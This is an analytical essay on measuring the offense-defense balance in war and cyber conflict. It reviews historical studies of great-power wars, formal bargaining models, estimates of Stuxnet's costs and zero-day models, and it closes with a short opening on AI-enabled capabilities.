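Levy's 1984 article, which rejected the general concept as too vague, also surveyed what historians had written about the balance in each period from 1495 to 1945. Historians agreed that offense was superior in 55 of those 450 years and that defense was superior in at most 130. They did not agree on the remaining years, which number at least 265, or 59 percent of the total.

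A test could use only the years for which historians agree on the balance, but those years may not be typical. Historians probably agree most easily about periods with famous, lopsided campaigns. If so, the measure of the balance would partly depend on the wars that the balance is supposed to explain.

### Van Evera's eight eras

Van Evera coded the balance himself. He divided European history into eight eras and asked whether military technology, doctrine, geography and domestic politics in each favored aggressors or defenders. He also asked how strongly outside powers opposed would-be conquerors, whether defensive alliances worked, and what leaders believed about these factors. He gave each factor roughly the weight it has in standard histories. The table shows his codings.

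| Era | Military factors favored | Leaders thought military factors favored | Diplomacy favored | Leaders thought diplomacy favored | Great-power warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Defenders | In between | In between | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | In between | Aggressors | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | In between | In between | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
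| 1871–90 | Defenders | In between | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Mixed | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | In between | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlates loosely with the actual balance and tightly with the balance leaders perceived. An era counts as a match if warfare was high when a factor favored aggressors, medium when the factor was in between, and low when it favored defenders. Van Evera's combined score for leaders' perceptions, which covers both military factors and diplomacy, matches the amount of warfare in seven of the eight eras. But this combined score is identical to the score for beliefs about diplomacy in every era, so dropping beliefs about military factors would not change the result. Beliefs about military factors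 match in only four eras.

The actual military balance does better, with six matches, so the theory's support doesn't come entirely from diplomacy. It fails most seriously for 1890–1918, when Van Evera thinks military factors favored defenders. He explains that era by what leaders believed. But if we measure every era by beliefs about military factors, the measure no longer fits the peace of 1871–90 or the Cold War.

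Some of the six matches are also open to dispute. Van Evera codes 1815–56 as favoring defenders partly because conservative governments gave up the mass armies of the Napoleonic Wars. Fearon replies that those governments still knew how to raise such armies. If every state kept a small army, the first to raise a large one would have had a great advantage in attacking. On that reading, the period was peaceful even though it favored offense.

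Van Evera gives the era from 1890 to 1918 a single score for warfare, although the great powers of Europe did not fight each other during its first 24 years, when by his account leaders greatly exaggerated how easy conquest was. The theory may still explain why the crisis of July 1914 was so dangerous, but it has more trouble explaining why no earlier crisis in the era led to a general war.

Van Evera also predicts that states with larger offensive opportunities and weaker defenses will fight more, and he finds that Prussia, later Germany, was the worst troublemaker. But in the data Fearon uses, France had fought 22 wars since 1815, Britain and Russia 19 each, and Germany fewer than half as many as any of them. The other three countries fought many of their wars at the edges of their empires, while Germany's wars included the two largest in history. So whether Germany was unusually warlike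 depends on whether one counts wars or weighs them by size.

Van Evera's article also covers ancient China and the United States since 1789. In China, the balance moved markedly toward offense between the Spring and Autumn period and the end of the Warring States period, so the theory predicts that wars became more common. It also predicts that the United States, protected by two oceans, started fewer wars than other countries. Van Evera reports that both cases support the theory. But as in Europe, the person coding the balance already knew when the wars had happened, so unconscious bias is hard to rule out.

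### Twenty wars against four

Fearon's method leaves less room for judgment. He codes a period as favoring defense if its wars between roughly equal opponents were long and indecisive, and as favoring offense if they were short and decisive. He compares the years from 1648 to 1789 with those from 1815 to 1913, using Levy's list of great-power wars. The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars separate the two periods, and the First World War ends the second, because these wars overturned what contemporaries believed about attack and defense.

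| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of these wars | 6 years | About 5 months |
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 | 18 |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |

By this measure, defense was stronger in the earlier period, but great powers fought each other more than three times as often then as in the later period. The four wars in the later period were the Crimean War, France's war with Austria in 1859, and Prussia's wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

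Military historians' descriptions of the earlier period support Fearon's coding. New fortresses, such as those Vauban built for Louis XIV, withstood artillery much better than medieval walls. An army that marched past one exposed its supply line, and besieging one could take the whole campaigning season. Frederick the Great, who had more success than most, wrote that the best a prince could hope for was a small frontier town or some land that wouldn't repay the cost of winning it. Van Evera agrees that military factors favored defenders before 1792, and disagrees with Fearon mainly about the period after 1815.

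Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in the number of wars. If great-power wars had been equally frequent in both periods, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 would occur only about 1 percent of the time. But the 24 wars provide only one comparison between a defensive and an offensive period. Much else changed between the periods, and any of those changes might explain the difference. The historian Paul Schroeder, for example, argues that the Vienna settlement of 1815 resolved many of the disputes that had kept Europe at war in the previous century.

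The theory could therefore be correct even though the correlation is the opposite of the one it predicts. Suppose stronger offense doubled the frequency of war after 1815, while better diplomacy cut it to a seventh. War would then be two-sevenths as frequent as before, as the table shows. Fearon accepts that something like this is possible. But the theory's defenders would then have to concede that conventional military technology matters much less than diplomacy. That is a large concession, because much of the theory's appeal comes from its emphasis on technology.

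Fearon also suggests that the better diplomacy may have been a response to stronger offense. After Napoleon, governments knew what a mass army could do, and they may have cooperated to keep anyone from using one again.

### What the length of a war measures

The length of wars is only a rough guide to the balance. Because wars are infrequent, Fearon needs periods of about 50 years or more to get a reasonable sample, so the method can't show whether the balance changed over a shorter period, such as 1850 to 1865.

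Wars can also be short for reasons unrelated to the ease of attack. Prussia stopped fighting Austria in 1866 partly because Bismarck feared that France or Russia would intervene if the war went on too long or Prussia took too much. Van Evera credits diplomacy with keeping all the wars of 1856–71 short and limited. If he is right, Fearon's measure counts the effect of diplomacy as evidence of offensive strength. A government's aims matter too, since seizing one province can take less time than overthrowing a dynasty.

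This makes the contrast between the periods less sharp than a fall from six years to five months suggests, but it probably doesn't reverse Fearon's coding. Siege warfare did make conquest slow before the French Revolution, and the Prussian victories of 1866 and 1870 were decisive.

Researchers also need periods in which the balance differed. The political scientist Ted Hopf compared European warfare in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. The number of leading powers changed between the two periods, but wars were about equally frequent. Hopf attributed this to the offense-defense balance, which he thought had stayed the same. As Fearon notes, such a comparison can at most be consistent with the theory. If neither the balance nor the frequency of war changed, researchers cannot tell whether one affects the other.

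### Neighbors and nuclear weapons

Fearon reports two patterns that support the theory. One is that states mostly fight their neighbors. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 involved states that shared a border or lay within 150 miles of each other by water. The theory predicts this because distance makes attacking harder.

The 88 percent figure understates the pattern, because most pairs of states are not neighbors. If neighbors made up a tenth of all pairs, a neighboring pair would have been about 66 times as likely to fight as a non-neighboring one. But neighbors also have more to fight about, such as borders, rivers and minorities with ties to the other state. Some of the difference surely comes from the difficulty of attacking at a distance, but we can't tell how much from this figure.

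The theory would also predict more wars far from home as transport became cheaper. Europeans did fight more and more wars overseas between the sixteenth century and 1900. Fearon expects that they fought fewer in the twentieth century, even though transport was cheaper still, and calls this an anomaly for the theory.

The other supporting pattern is the absence of war between major powers in the nuclear age. When Fearon wrote, this peace had lasted 51 years, and he warned against reading too much into it because Europe had gone 38 years without a serious great-power war after 1815 and 43 years after 1871. The peace has now lasted more than 80 years. Fearon estimates that great powers fought each other about five times per century after Napoleon. At that rate, the chance of going 51 years without such a war is about 8 percent, and the chance of going 80 years is about 2 percent. (Levy's list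 counts the Korean War, in which China fought the United States, as a great-power war. Starting in 1953 instead raises the second figure only slightly.)

So something other than luck probably kept the peace after 1945, and nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate. But they may have done so without changing the balance between attack and defense. A weapon that makes war catastrophic for everyone gives an attacker a reason to hold back, even if it makes defending just as terrible. Fearon isn't sure how much of the peace to credit to the fear of catastrophe and how much to a change in the balance.

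### Why easier conquest might make rulers cautious

Fearon explains the calmer nineteenth century by arguing that a stronger offense makes war a bigger gamble for rulers. He illustrates this with a state that controls a share x of its region and gets utility √x from it, so it values extra territory most when it has little. Going from nothing to a quarter of the region raises its utility by 0.5, while going from three-quarters to all of it adds only 0.13.

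Suppose decisive technology gives the state an even chance of winning everything or losing everything. Its expected utility from war is

½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5.

If a stalemate that leaves it with half the region is as likely as total victory or total defeat, its expected utility is

⅓ × √1 + ⅓ × √0.5 + ⅓ × √0 ≈ 0.57.

The state expects to hold half the region on average in both cases, but it prefers the war that might end in stalemate. It would accept a peaceful share as low as 0.25 to avoid a decisive war, because √0.25 is 0.5, but it insists on about 0.32 when stalemate is possible. If its rival has the same preferences, decisive war leaves more room for a peaceful bargain, since any division that gives the state between 0.25 and 0.75 prevents war, compared with between 0.32 and 0.68 when stalemate is possible.

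This effect disappears quickly if decisive technology also favors whoever attacks. In an all-or-nothing war, a state's expected utility equals its chance of winning. An attacker with a 57 percent chance therefore values war as much as a state that might fight to a stalemate, and the extra room for bargaining is gone. If whichever state attacks has a better than 71 percent chance, no division satisfies both states. Fearon acknowledges that stronger offense can make war more or less likely, but judging by these thresholds, the usual danger could easily outweigh the added caution.

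Some evidence suggests that rulers had reason to become more cautious. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne to an enemy or a domestic revolt after a war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller found in a 1992 study that between 1815 and 1975, 18.8 percent of regimes at war fell violently during the war or within three years of its end, about twice the rate for states at peace. The rate was 29.5 percent for regimes that lost and 44 percent for those that lost a war they had started.

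Major powers that started wars also won more often, 53 percent of the time in the eighteenth century and 74 percent in the nineteenth. Fearon takes this as a sign that rulers had become more selective about which wars to start. But the side that starts a war should also win more often if attacking has become easier, so the figures fit either explanation.

Politics changed at the same time as armies. Before the Revolution, kings claimed to rule by divine right and fought with hired soldiers. Afterward they increasingly had to justify a war, and especially a defeat, to their subjects. Fearon thinks both changes made rulers cautious, but his comparison of two periods can't separate their effects.

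Fearon's argument does explain Britain's record, which Van Evera's theory has trouble explaining. The Channel protected Britain, so it should have had less reason to fight than France or Germany, yet it was among the states that fought the most wars. Fearon argues that Britain could fight colonial wars safely because its enemies in them were never going to reach London. The same reasoning would make the United States freer to fight abroad, while Van Evera expects its security to make it more peaceful.

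Nuclear weapons can't help decide between the two views. They make conquest harder, which should reduce war under the usual theory, and add a small chance of annihilation, which should reduce it under Fearon's.

### When a stronger offense leaves states better off

Counting wars also leaves out how much harm they do. Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe include this harm in their model, in which states' welfare first falls and then rises as offensive advantage grows.

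In the simplest version, two equal states each have an income of 1 per period, spend a on arms and split a prize worth v. A war eliminates one of them. The winner keeps its income, takes the whole prize, gains r from ruling the loser's territory and no longer needs an army, but it has to pay a cost c in every period. Each period counts for d times as much as the one before. If p is the attacker's chance of winning, the two options are worth

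peace: (1 − a + v/2) / (1 − d)

attack: 1 − a + p × [v − c + d(1 + r)] / (1 − d).

With v = 0.4, c = 0.3, r = 0.5 and d = 0.9, if arms use up 10 percent of income, peace is worth 11 and attacking is worth 0.9 + 14.5p, so attacking is better than peace only if the chance of winning, p, is above 70 percent. If arms use up 40 percent, peace is worth 8 and the threshold falls to just above 51 percent. A state might therefore start a war to escape the cost of staying armed, even without a special grievance.

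As offense gets stronger, states first have to spend more and more on arms to deter each other, until deterrence fails and they fight. If offense gets stronger still, the wars become less damaging.

The first has to do with how much an extra soldier is worth. The model uses a contest success function, a formula that turns both sides' investments into the attacker's probability of success. One simple formula of this kind is

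p = mA / (mA + D),

where A and D are the two sides' arms and m is larger when offense is stronger. Suppose the sides start with equal arms and the attacker adds 10 percent. If m is 1, so that neither attack nor defense has an advantage, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent. If m is 9, its chance rises only from 90 to 90.8 percent. Extra arms do the most good when attack and defense are evenly matched, so that is where states put the largest share of their resources into war.

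The model's fullest version also treats a war as a series of operations. When offense is strong, an early operation is more likely to settle the war, which may otherwise stall and require many more.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe cite Japan, where more than a century of civil war ended around 1600 after new weapons and better-organized armies let three successive warlords unify the country. More than 250 years of peace followed. In cases like this, much of the benefit comes from having only one state left, with no rival to arm against. The model therefore applies poorly to nineteenth-century Europe, where the great powers usually survived their defeats.

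The death tolls in Fearon's data fit the model only partly. Wars involving a great power killed far fewer soldiers on average after 1815, when offense was stronger by his measure. But the median for wars between great powers rose from about 50,000 battle deaths to 107,000. The second figure is based on only four wars, so it doesn't mean much.

The model is also not a reason for governments to welcome offensive weapons. States do best when defense is strong, and leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of attrition instead. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe cite Japan's invasion of China in 1937 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, among other examples. They also point out that states can merge peacefully, as the American states did, and get the benefits of unity without a war.

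### Statistical tests

Comparisons between long periods can't separate the effects of the balance from those of everything else that changed. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney tried to separate them statistically in *Offense-defense theory* (2005). To assess the strong claim that the balance is the "master key" to war and peace, they tested whether shifts in it affect how often international conflicts occur, and whether it explains conflict better than rival theories do.

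They used two outcomes, wars and militarized interstate disputes. The second category includes threats and displays of force as well as actual fighting, so it provides many more cases. They analyzed both across the whole international system with event-count models, which are suited to outcomes that can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on. A typical model of this kind has the form

log(expected conflicts in a year) = b₀ + b₁ × balance + b₂ × other conditions.

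If b₁ were 0.4, moving one step toward offense would multiply the expected number of conflicts by e^0.4, or about 1.5, with the other conditions unchanged. If the theory is right, b₁ should be clearly above zero. If the balance is the main cause of war, it should also affect the number of conflicts more than the other conditions do.

The results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, while other theories of international relations had important explanatory power. In one respect, this is stronger evidence than Fearon's comparison, because the model can take account of several causes at once.

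Any test of whether the balance predicts war is limited by how well researchers can measure the balance. Random errors in classifying years usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose years that favor offense average six disputes and years that favor defense average three. If a researcher puts 30 percent of each kind of year in the wrong group, the averages become 5.1 and 3.9, a difference of about 30 percent instead of 100 percent. Errors on this scale are quite possible, since historians could not agree on more than half the years in Levy's survey.

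Any yearly test also has fewer independent observations than it seems to. If the balance stays the same for 40 years, those years are closer to one observation than to 40. Van Evera's eight eras contain only seven transitions, so a statistical model could easily miss a moderate effect. It would be harder to miss an effect as large as the one Van Evera claims, so the result counts more against the strong version of the theory than against a modest one.

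Karen Ruth Adams's article *Attack and Conquer?* (2003) is more favorable to the theory. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Offense, Defense, and War*, a collection that includes the article, Adams found that the theory worked reasonably well for conflicts between great powers but not for conflicts with lesser states. It also became less reliable over time unless the analysis accounted for changes in lethality, protection and deterrence. Adams therefore proposed treating deterrence as a third category alongside offense and defense, which avoids classifying a missile aimed at a city as defensive.

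The difference between great powers and lesser states is what one would expect from Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio. Suppose the ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, making attack much easier. A state with 1.5 times its rival's resources goes from having half of what it needs (1.5/3) to having more than enough (1.5/1.2). A state with ten times its rival's resources has more than enough at either ratio. The balance should therefore matter most between states of similar strength. A count of all the world's conflicts could hide an effect among equals because it includes many conflicts between unequal opponents.

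### What a system-wide test can refute

A more basic objection to system-wide tests is that Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance for one pair of states at a time. Suppose a continent has ten pairs of rivals. In five of them attack is easy, and the chance of war is 4 percent a year. In the other five attack is hard, and the chance is 1 percent. The continent can expect 0.25 wars a year. Then new artillery opens the mountain passes that protected the second group, while new fortifications close the plains that exposed the first. Attack is now easy in the second group and hard in the first, but the continent can still expect 0.25 wars a year. A system-wide test would show no effect, even though easy attack makes war four times as likely in every pair.

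A null result for the whole system doesn't refute a theory about pairs of states, but it does count against Jervis and Van Evera, who make claims about whole periods. Van Evera's first prediction is that war will be more common in periods when conquest is easy or leaders believe it is, so Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney can fairly test it at that level. Defenders of the theory who reject system-wide tests because the balance exists between pairs of states can't also cite Van Evera's eight eras as support.

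The finding about neighbors is a crude test at the level of pairs, with distance as a proxy for the cost ratio. A better test would compare different kinds of neighbors, such as those that share a mountain border and those that share a plain, while accounting for their relative power and how much they have to quarrel about. An even better test would follow the same pair before and after its balance changed, as when Israel captured the Golan Heights.

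Even then, researchers would have few wars to work with. Suppose half the comparable pairs had low cost ratios and half had high ones. If a low ratio made war four times as likely, about 54 of the 67 wars in Fearon's data would fall in the low-ratio group, a difference that would be easy to detect. If it made war only 20 percent more likely, the split would be about 37 to 30, which could easily happen by chance. There are more militarized disputes than wars, which would help, but many of these disputes are threats that neither side expected to carry out, and such threats may have little to do with how easy it is to conquer a neighbor.

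## Measuring the balance in cyber conflict

Computer intrusions happen every day, so cyber conflict gives researchers more cases for comparing attack with defense than the few dozen wars available for testing offense-defense theory. But cyberattackers rarely take territory, so analysts can't apply the territorial cost ratio until they decide what else would count as success.

A spy wants to copy files, preferably unnoticed, so an analyst could ask what it costs to steal a particular set. If an attacker wants to disrupt a bank, the measure might be the number of hours that customers can't use it. Sabotage succeeds if a machine breaks. Coercion succeeds only if the victim gives in, regardless of what the attacker steals or breaks.

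An attack can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of its capital, and attackers spent about four weeks flooding the websites of its government, banks and newspapers with traffic. In *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Malone (2012) judges that the attackers succeeded on every level. They caused weeks of disruption, but Estonia never moved the memorial back. American operations against North Korea's missile program also had mixed results. According to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, they failed to halt weapons development but showed what the United States could do without escalating the conflict.

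### The case for offense and the case against it

Most scholars and policymakers think cyberspace favors offense. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says this is mainly because modern networks are complex and because the attacker can choose the time and method, while the defender has to guard against every kind of attack.

Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, collect further reasons from other writers for thinking that cyberspace favors the attacker. Cyberattacks are fast, distance doesn't slow them down, and victims often can't tell who attacked. Private companies own much of the infrastructure governments want to protect. Even if both sides spend the same amount to find a flaw in a program, the defender also has to fix it on every computer, while the attacker needs only one computer without the fix.

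On the other side, the strategist Colin Gray argues that attackers need detailed, current intelligence about their targets, which is expensive. Gray also thinks that a country can absorb cyberattacks and carry on, as Britain did under German bombing. Joseph Nye, a scholar of international relations, points out that people built cyberspace and can redesign it, unlike a mountain range. For example, most computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, so an attacker can sometimes get a computer to run instructions disguised as data. Keeping the two in separate memories would prevent that kind of attack.

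These arguments are partly about different goals. Suppose an attack works against one company in a thousand. A criminal who tries it on 100,000 companies can expect about 100 victims, while a government trying to get into one particular company has a 0.1 percent chance. With the same tools, attack looks easy to the criminal and hopeless to the government. Smythe makes a related distinction in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, arguing that costs and skills favor the defense when an attacker wants to degrade an enemy's capabilities rather than spy or cause a brief disruption.

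### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that nobody can assess the balance for cyberspace as a whole, only for particular adversaries with particular skills and technologies. Slayton's measure compares two quantities:

value of the attack to the attacker − cost of attacking

value of the defense to the defender − cost of defending.

Slayton argues that the costs depend mainly on how well people and organizations manage complex technology. A large system may contain so many flaws that its owner can't find them all before an attacker finds one. But a software company can check for common mistakes before it releases a program, and an owner can inspect the whole system, whereas an intruder has only a few ways in. In the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton attributes most defensive failures to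 poor management and the attackers' successes to their simpler goals.

This makes skill part of the balance, which Glaser and Kaufmann tried to avoid. Their optimality assumption would have an analyst suppose that every system owner installs security fixes promptly. Cyberspace might then favor defense even while real attackers keep getting in.

Slayton applied the measure to Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant was not connected to the Internet, so the worm had to get in on removable drives. Slayton attributed most of the expense to intelligence. To damage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers needed to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. The operation set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three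 months.

Malone had estimated the costs five years earlier and reached the opposite conclusion.

| | Attackers' cost | Iran's defensive cost | Attackers' cost divided by Iran's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malone | $4.7 million | $34.3 million | 0.14 |
| Slayton | Hundreds of millions | Tens of millions | Roughly 10 |

Malone and Slayton roughly agree about Iran's spending, so nearly all of the difference between their estimates comes from what they think the attackers spent. Malone counted ten people working for four years at US government salaries, their computing costs, one $20,000 centrifuge for testing, and an extra 25 percent for secrecy. That count leaves out most of the spying, which makes Slayton's figure more believable. A later Dutch media report, described in Cluley's *Stuxnet*, put the cost at about a billion dollars.

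Malone's figure for Iran is also very rough. He averages three guesses at the country's nuclear budget and assumes that Iran spent the same share of it on protection, including guards and fences, as the US nuclear weapons agency does.

In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton accepts that the analysis produced only order-of-magnitude estimates. If "hundreds of millions" means $100 million to $900 million and "tens of millions" means $10 million to $90 million, the ratio of offensive to defensive costs could be from 1.1 to 90. Offense cost more across this range, but the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether it cost slightly more or vastly more.

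Stuxnet broke centrifuges, so the attackers spent enough for sabotage. If they wanted to stop Iran from enriching uranium, they failed, and all we can conclude is that success would have required more than they spent.

Costs may not have mattered much to either side. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. Suppose the attack cost $300 million, the defense cost $30 million, and each side valued success at $10 billion. The net value would be $9.7 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for the defenders, and doubling the attackers' costs would reduce theirs only to $9.4 billion. Even a three-month delay might be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times the cost of the attack. The United States also hoped to avert an Israeli air strike on Natanz, and counting the months of delay doesn't capture that benefit.

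This explains why the governments would pay so much. But net value, like Fearon's A − D, reflects how badly each side wants to win, so it is a poor measure of how hard the attack was.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with fairly cheap protection. Slayton replies that it deserves study because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, and notes that Russia blacked out parts of Ukraine's electric grid in 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason to study the case. Stuxnet is enough to refute the claim that offense is always cheaper, though one operation can't show what sabotage usually costs.

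### What happens when both sides invest more

Slayton's estimates describe one operation at one level of spending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the balance changes as both sides spend more, such as whether attacking gets easier or harder if hackers and security teams both double their efforts.

They answer with a contest success function like Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's, but they allow any measure of success, not only the probability of victory:

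expected success = F(A, D),

where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Success could mean square kilometers captured, files stolen or hours of disruption, so the function also suits attacks that partly succeed.

An analyst can use this function to get a cost ratio by finding how much the attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success, or can fix both budgets and see how well the attacker does. Either result may depend on how much the defender invests.

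Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model shows why. Suppose a front has ten sectors, each with room for ten brigades a side, and an attacker loses two brigades for every defending brigade it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its brigades evenly. The attacker puts ten brigades in each of as many sectors as it can.

| Brigades on each side | Defending brigades per sector | Sectors attacked | Brigades that break through |
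|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. As both grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can concentrate against a thin line in more places. Eventually the defender has enough troops everywhere, and the attacker runs out of room to concentrate. The model leaves out reinforcements, but Garfinkel and Dafoe find that adding them doesn't seem to remove the pattern.

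Their cyber model works in much the same way, with software flaws instead of sectors. It concerns zero days, which are flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. (Stuxnet used four of them in Windows.) Attackers and defenders both search for flaws, and the attacker gets a zero day whenever it finds one that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them on average, then

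expected zero days = A × (N − D) / N,

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With ten flaws and equal efforts, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and 0.9 again when each finds nine.

The effort an attacker needs relative to the defender also falls and then rises as the defender finds more flaws. An attacker needs 1.1 times the defender's effort to expect to find one zero day when the defender finds one flaw, but only 0.4 times when the defender finds five. The ratio returns to 1.1 when the defender finds nine, and beyond nine no amount of effort is enough.

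Often one zero day is all an attacker needs. As an illustration, suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the chance of at least one zero day is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of at least one zero day |
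|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If both sides improve equally, defenders have to find 90 percent of the flaws just to be as safe as they were when each side found 10 percent. Their large gains come when both sides are close to finding every flaw.

Real software is hard to place in this table because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so searching for flaws does defenders little good. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 6 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. These findings suggest that software was then near the top of the table, where more investment on both sides favors offense. AI systems that find flaws move both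 sides further down the table.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the example, both sides have the same budget, and each starts with a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw. If the defender doubles its chance to 20 percent, the attacker's chance of getting a zero day falls only from 61 to 57 percent. If the attacker doubles its chance of finding each flaw instead, its chance of getting a zero day rises to 86 percent. When both sides start by finding 90 percent of flaws, improvement helps the defender more. A defender that improves to 99 percent cuts the attacker's chance of getting a zero day from 61 to 9 percent, while an attacker that makes the same improvement gains very little.

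Slow patching can undo this. Suppose both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, but the target hasn't yet installed one in five of the available fixes. The attacker's chance of finding a usable flaw rises from 9 to 90 percent. These flaws would no longer be zero days, since the defender knows about them, but the attacker could still use them. A defender that is excellent at finding flaws but slow to install fixes may therefore be almost as exposed as one that finds half the flaws and fixes them immediately.

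New flaws matter for a similar reason. If an update adds two flaws, and each side has so far had only a 50 percent chance of finding each one, the attacker's chance rises from 9 to 49 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic long-run conclusion holds only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them.

The independence assumption, on the other hand, favors the attacker. If both sides use similar tools, they tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both find is not a zero day. When each side finds half the flaws, a correlation of 0.5 between their discoveries lowers the attacker's chance of finding a zero day from 94 to 74 percent.

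*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) uses data on more than 2,600 flaws to estimate how often separate parties find the same one. Researchers could also use such overlaps to estimate how many flaws remain. If two independent teams find 50 and 40 flaws, with 10 in common, the program probably has about 50 × 40 / 10, or 200, in total. But if the teams find the same flaws because they use the same tools, the true number is higher.

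Some attacks rely on human error rather than on a limited supply of flaws. Valeriano cites Nye's observation that almost every intrusion into US networks involves human error. If a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 0.1 percent chance of opening a malicious attachment, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting in. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, growing investment favors defense only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, which is hard when each employee is a point of attack.

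### What researchers can observe

Valeriano and Slayton disagree about whether better data are possible. Valeriano thinks breaches are public enough for systematic study and that wargames could show how often attacks succeed. Slayton replies that victims hide many breaches and that intruders rarely reveal the failed attempts they also had to pay for. An organizer of the National Security Agency's yearly cyber defense exercise told Slayton that they didn't count intrusion attempts because recording them would distract the participants. The organizer also said the exercise wasn't realistic enough to be good evidence.

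Researchers can at least measure how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure and how quickly defenders fix it. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* combines these measures. The company, which sells software for managing such flaws, supplied data from nearly 500 organizations on flaws disclosed between 2017 and 2020. Analysts at the Cyentia Institute drew one curve for the share of fixes that organizations had made by each date and another for the share of attacks that had occurred. The area between the curves is the defender's advantage, which is negative if attacks happen faster than fixes.

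Defenders were ahead overall, but their advantage varied widely between software makers. Organizations fixed half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, and both companies scored around 0.5. Fixing half the flaws in Linux and SAP software took roughly 900 days. Fixes for Siemens and WordPress products were ahead of attacks for only 3 of the 24 months. Attack speeds varied much less, so most of the differences reflect how easily customers can install updates, which supports Slayton's emphasis on organization.

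The score is less reassuring than it looks because one percentage is a share of vulnerable computers and the other is a share of the attacks that sensors eventually detected. Suppose an organization has fixed 950 of its 1,000 computers before most of the attacks arrive. It gets a good score, but an attacker with a 10 percent chance of getting into each of the other 50 is almost certain to get into at least one.

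The time to exploit also misses attacks that nobody has detected yet. In Kenna Security's data, 17 percent of exploited flaws showed activity on the day that security companies released a way to detect it, so some of those attacks had probably started earlier. The average time to patch counts every flaw equally, although attackers exploited only 3.7 percent of them, so an organization that fixes those few first may be much safer than its average suggests.

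The data can still show what helps each side. When someone published working attack code before a fix was available, attacks came 98 days earlier on average, and organizations took 10 days longer to fix the flaw. Publication probably helped attackers, though some of the difference may arise because people write such code for the flaws most attractive to attack.

The price of software flaws is another indicator. Zerodium, which bought flaws to resell to governments, raised its top offer for a way into an iPhone from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2 million in 2019. This could mean that iPhones had become harder to attack, or that more governments wanted to attack them. Zerodium may also never have paid the advertised price, which excludes the cost of choosing a target and using what the attacker finds there.

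Defenders' budgets are easier to find than the cost of stopping a given attack. Malone estimated that the attackers who targeted Estonia spent $72,000, mostly on renting hijacked computers, while the defenders spent $30.5 million, or $424 for every dollar the attackers spent. But this ratio compares four weeks of attacks with a full year of security spending, which also protected Estonia from other attackers. Counting only four weeks of defense cuts the figure to about $33.

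Losses are the most visible indicator and perhaps the least useful for measuring the balance. The losses from Internet crime that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Much of this was fraud that involved no break-in, and the total also grows when people keep more money online or report more crimes. The total excludes what attackers spent. It also excludes the gains from espionage, which may be large when one government secretly copies another's military plans.

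## Whether the balance can be measured for AI-enabled capabilities

A bank's security team and a gang that wants to rob the bank can buy the same AI model. Whether the model shifts the offense-defense balance depends on how much it helps each of them, so an analyst has to measure both effects and find a way to compare them.

### What a measure would need

The claim that AI favors offense is too vague to measure because it leaves out who is attacking, what they want and what each side spends. For example, AI may help a scammer who fakes a voice on the phone far more than it helps a spy.

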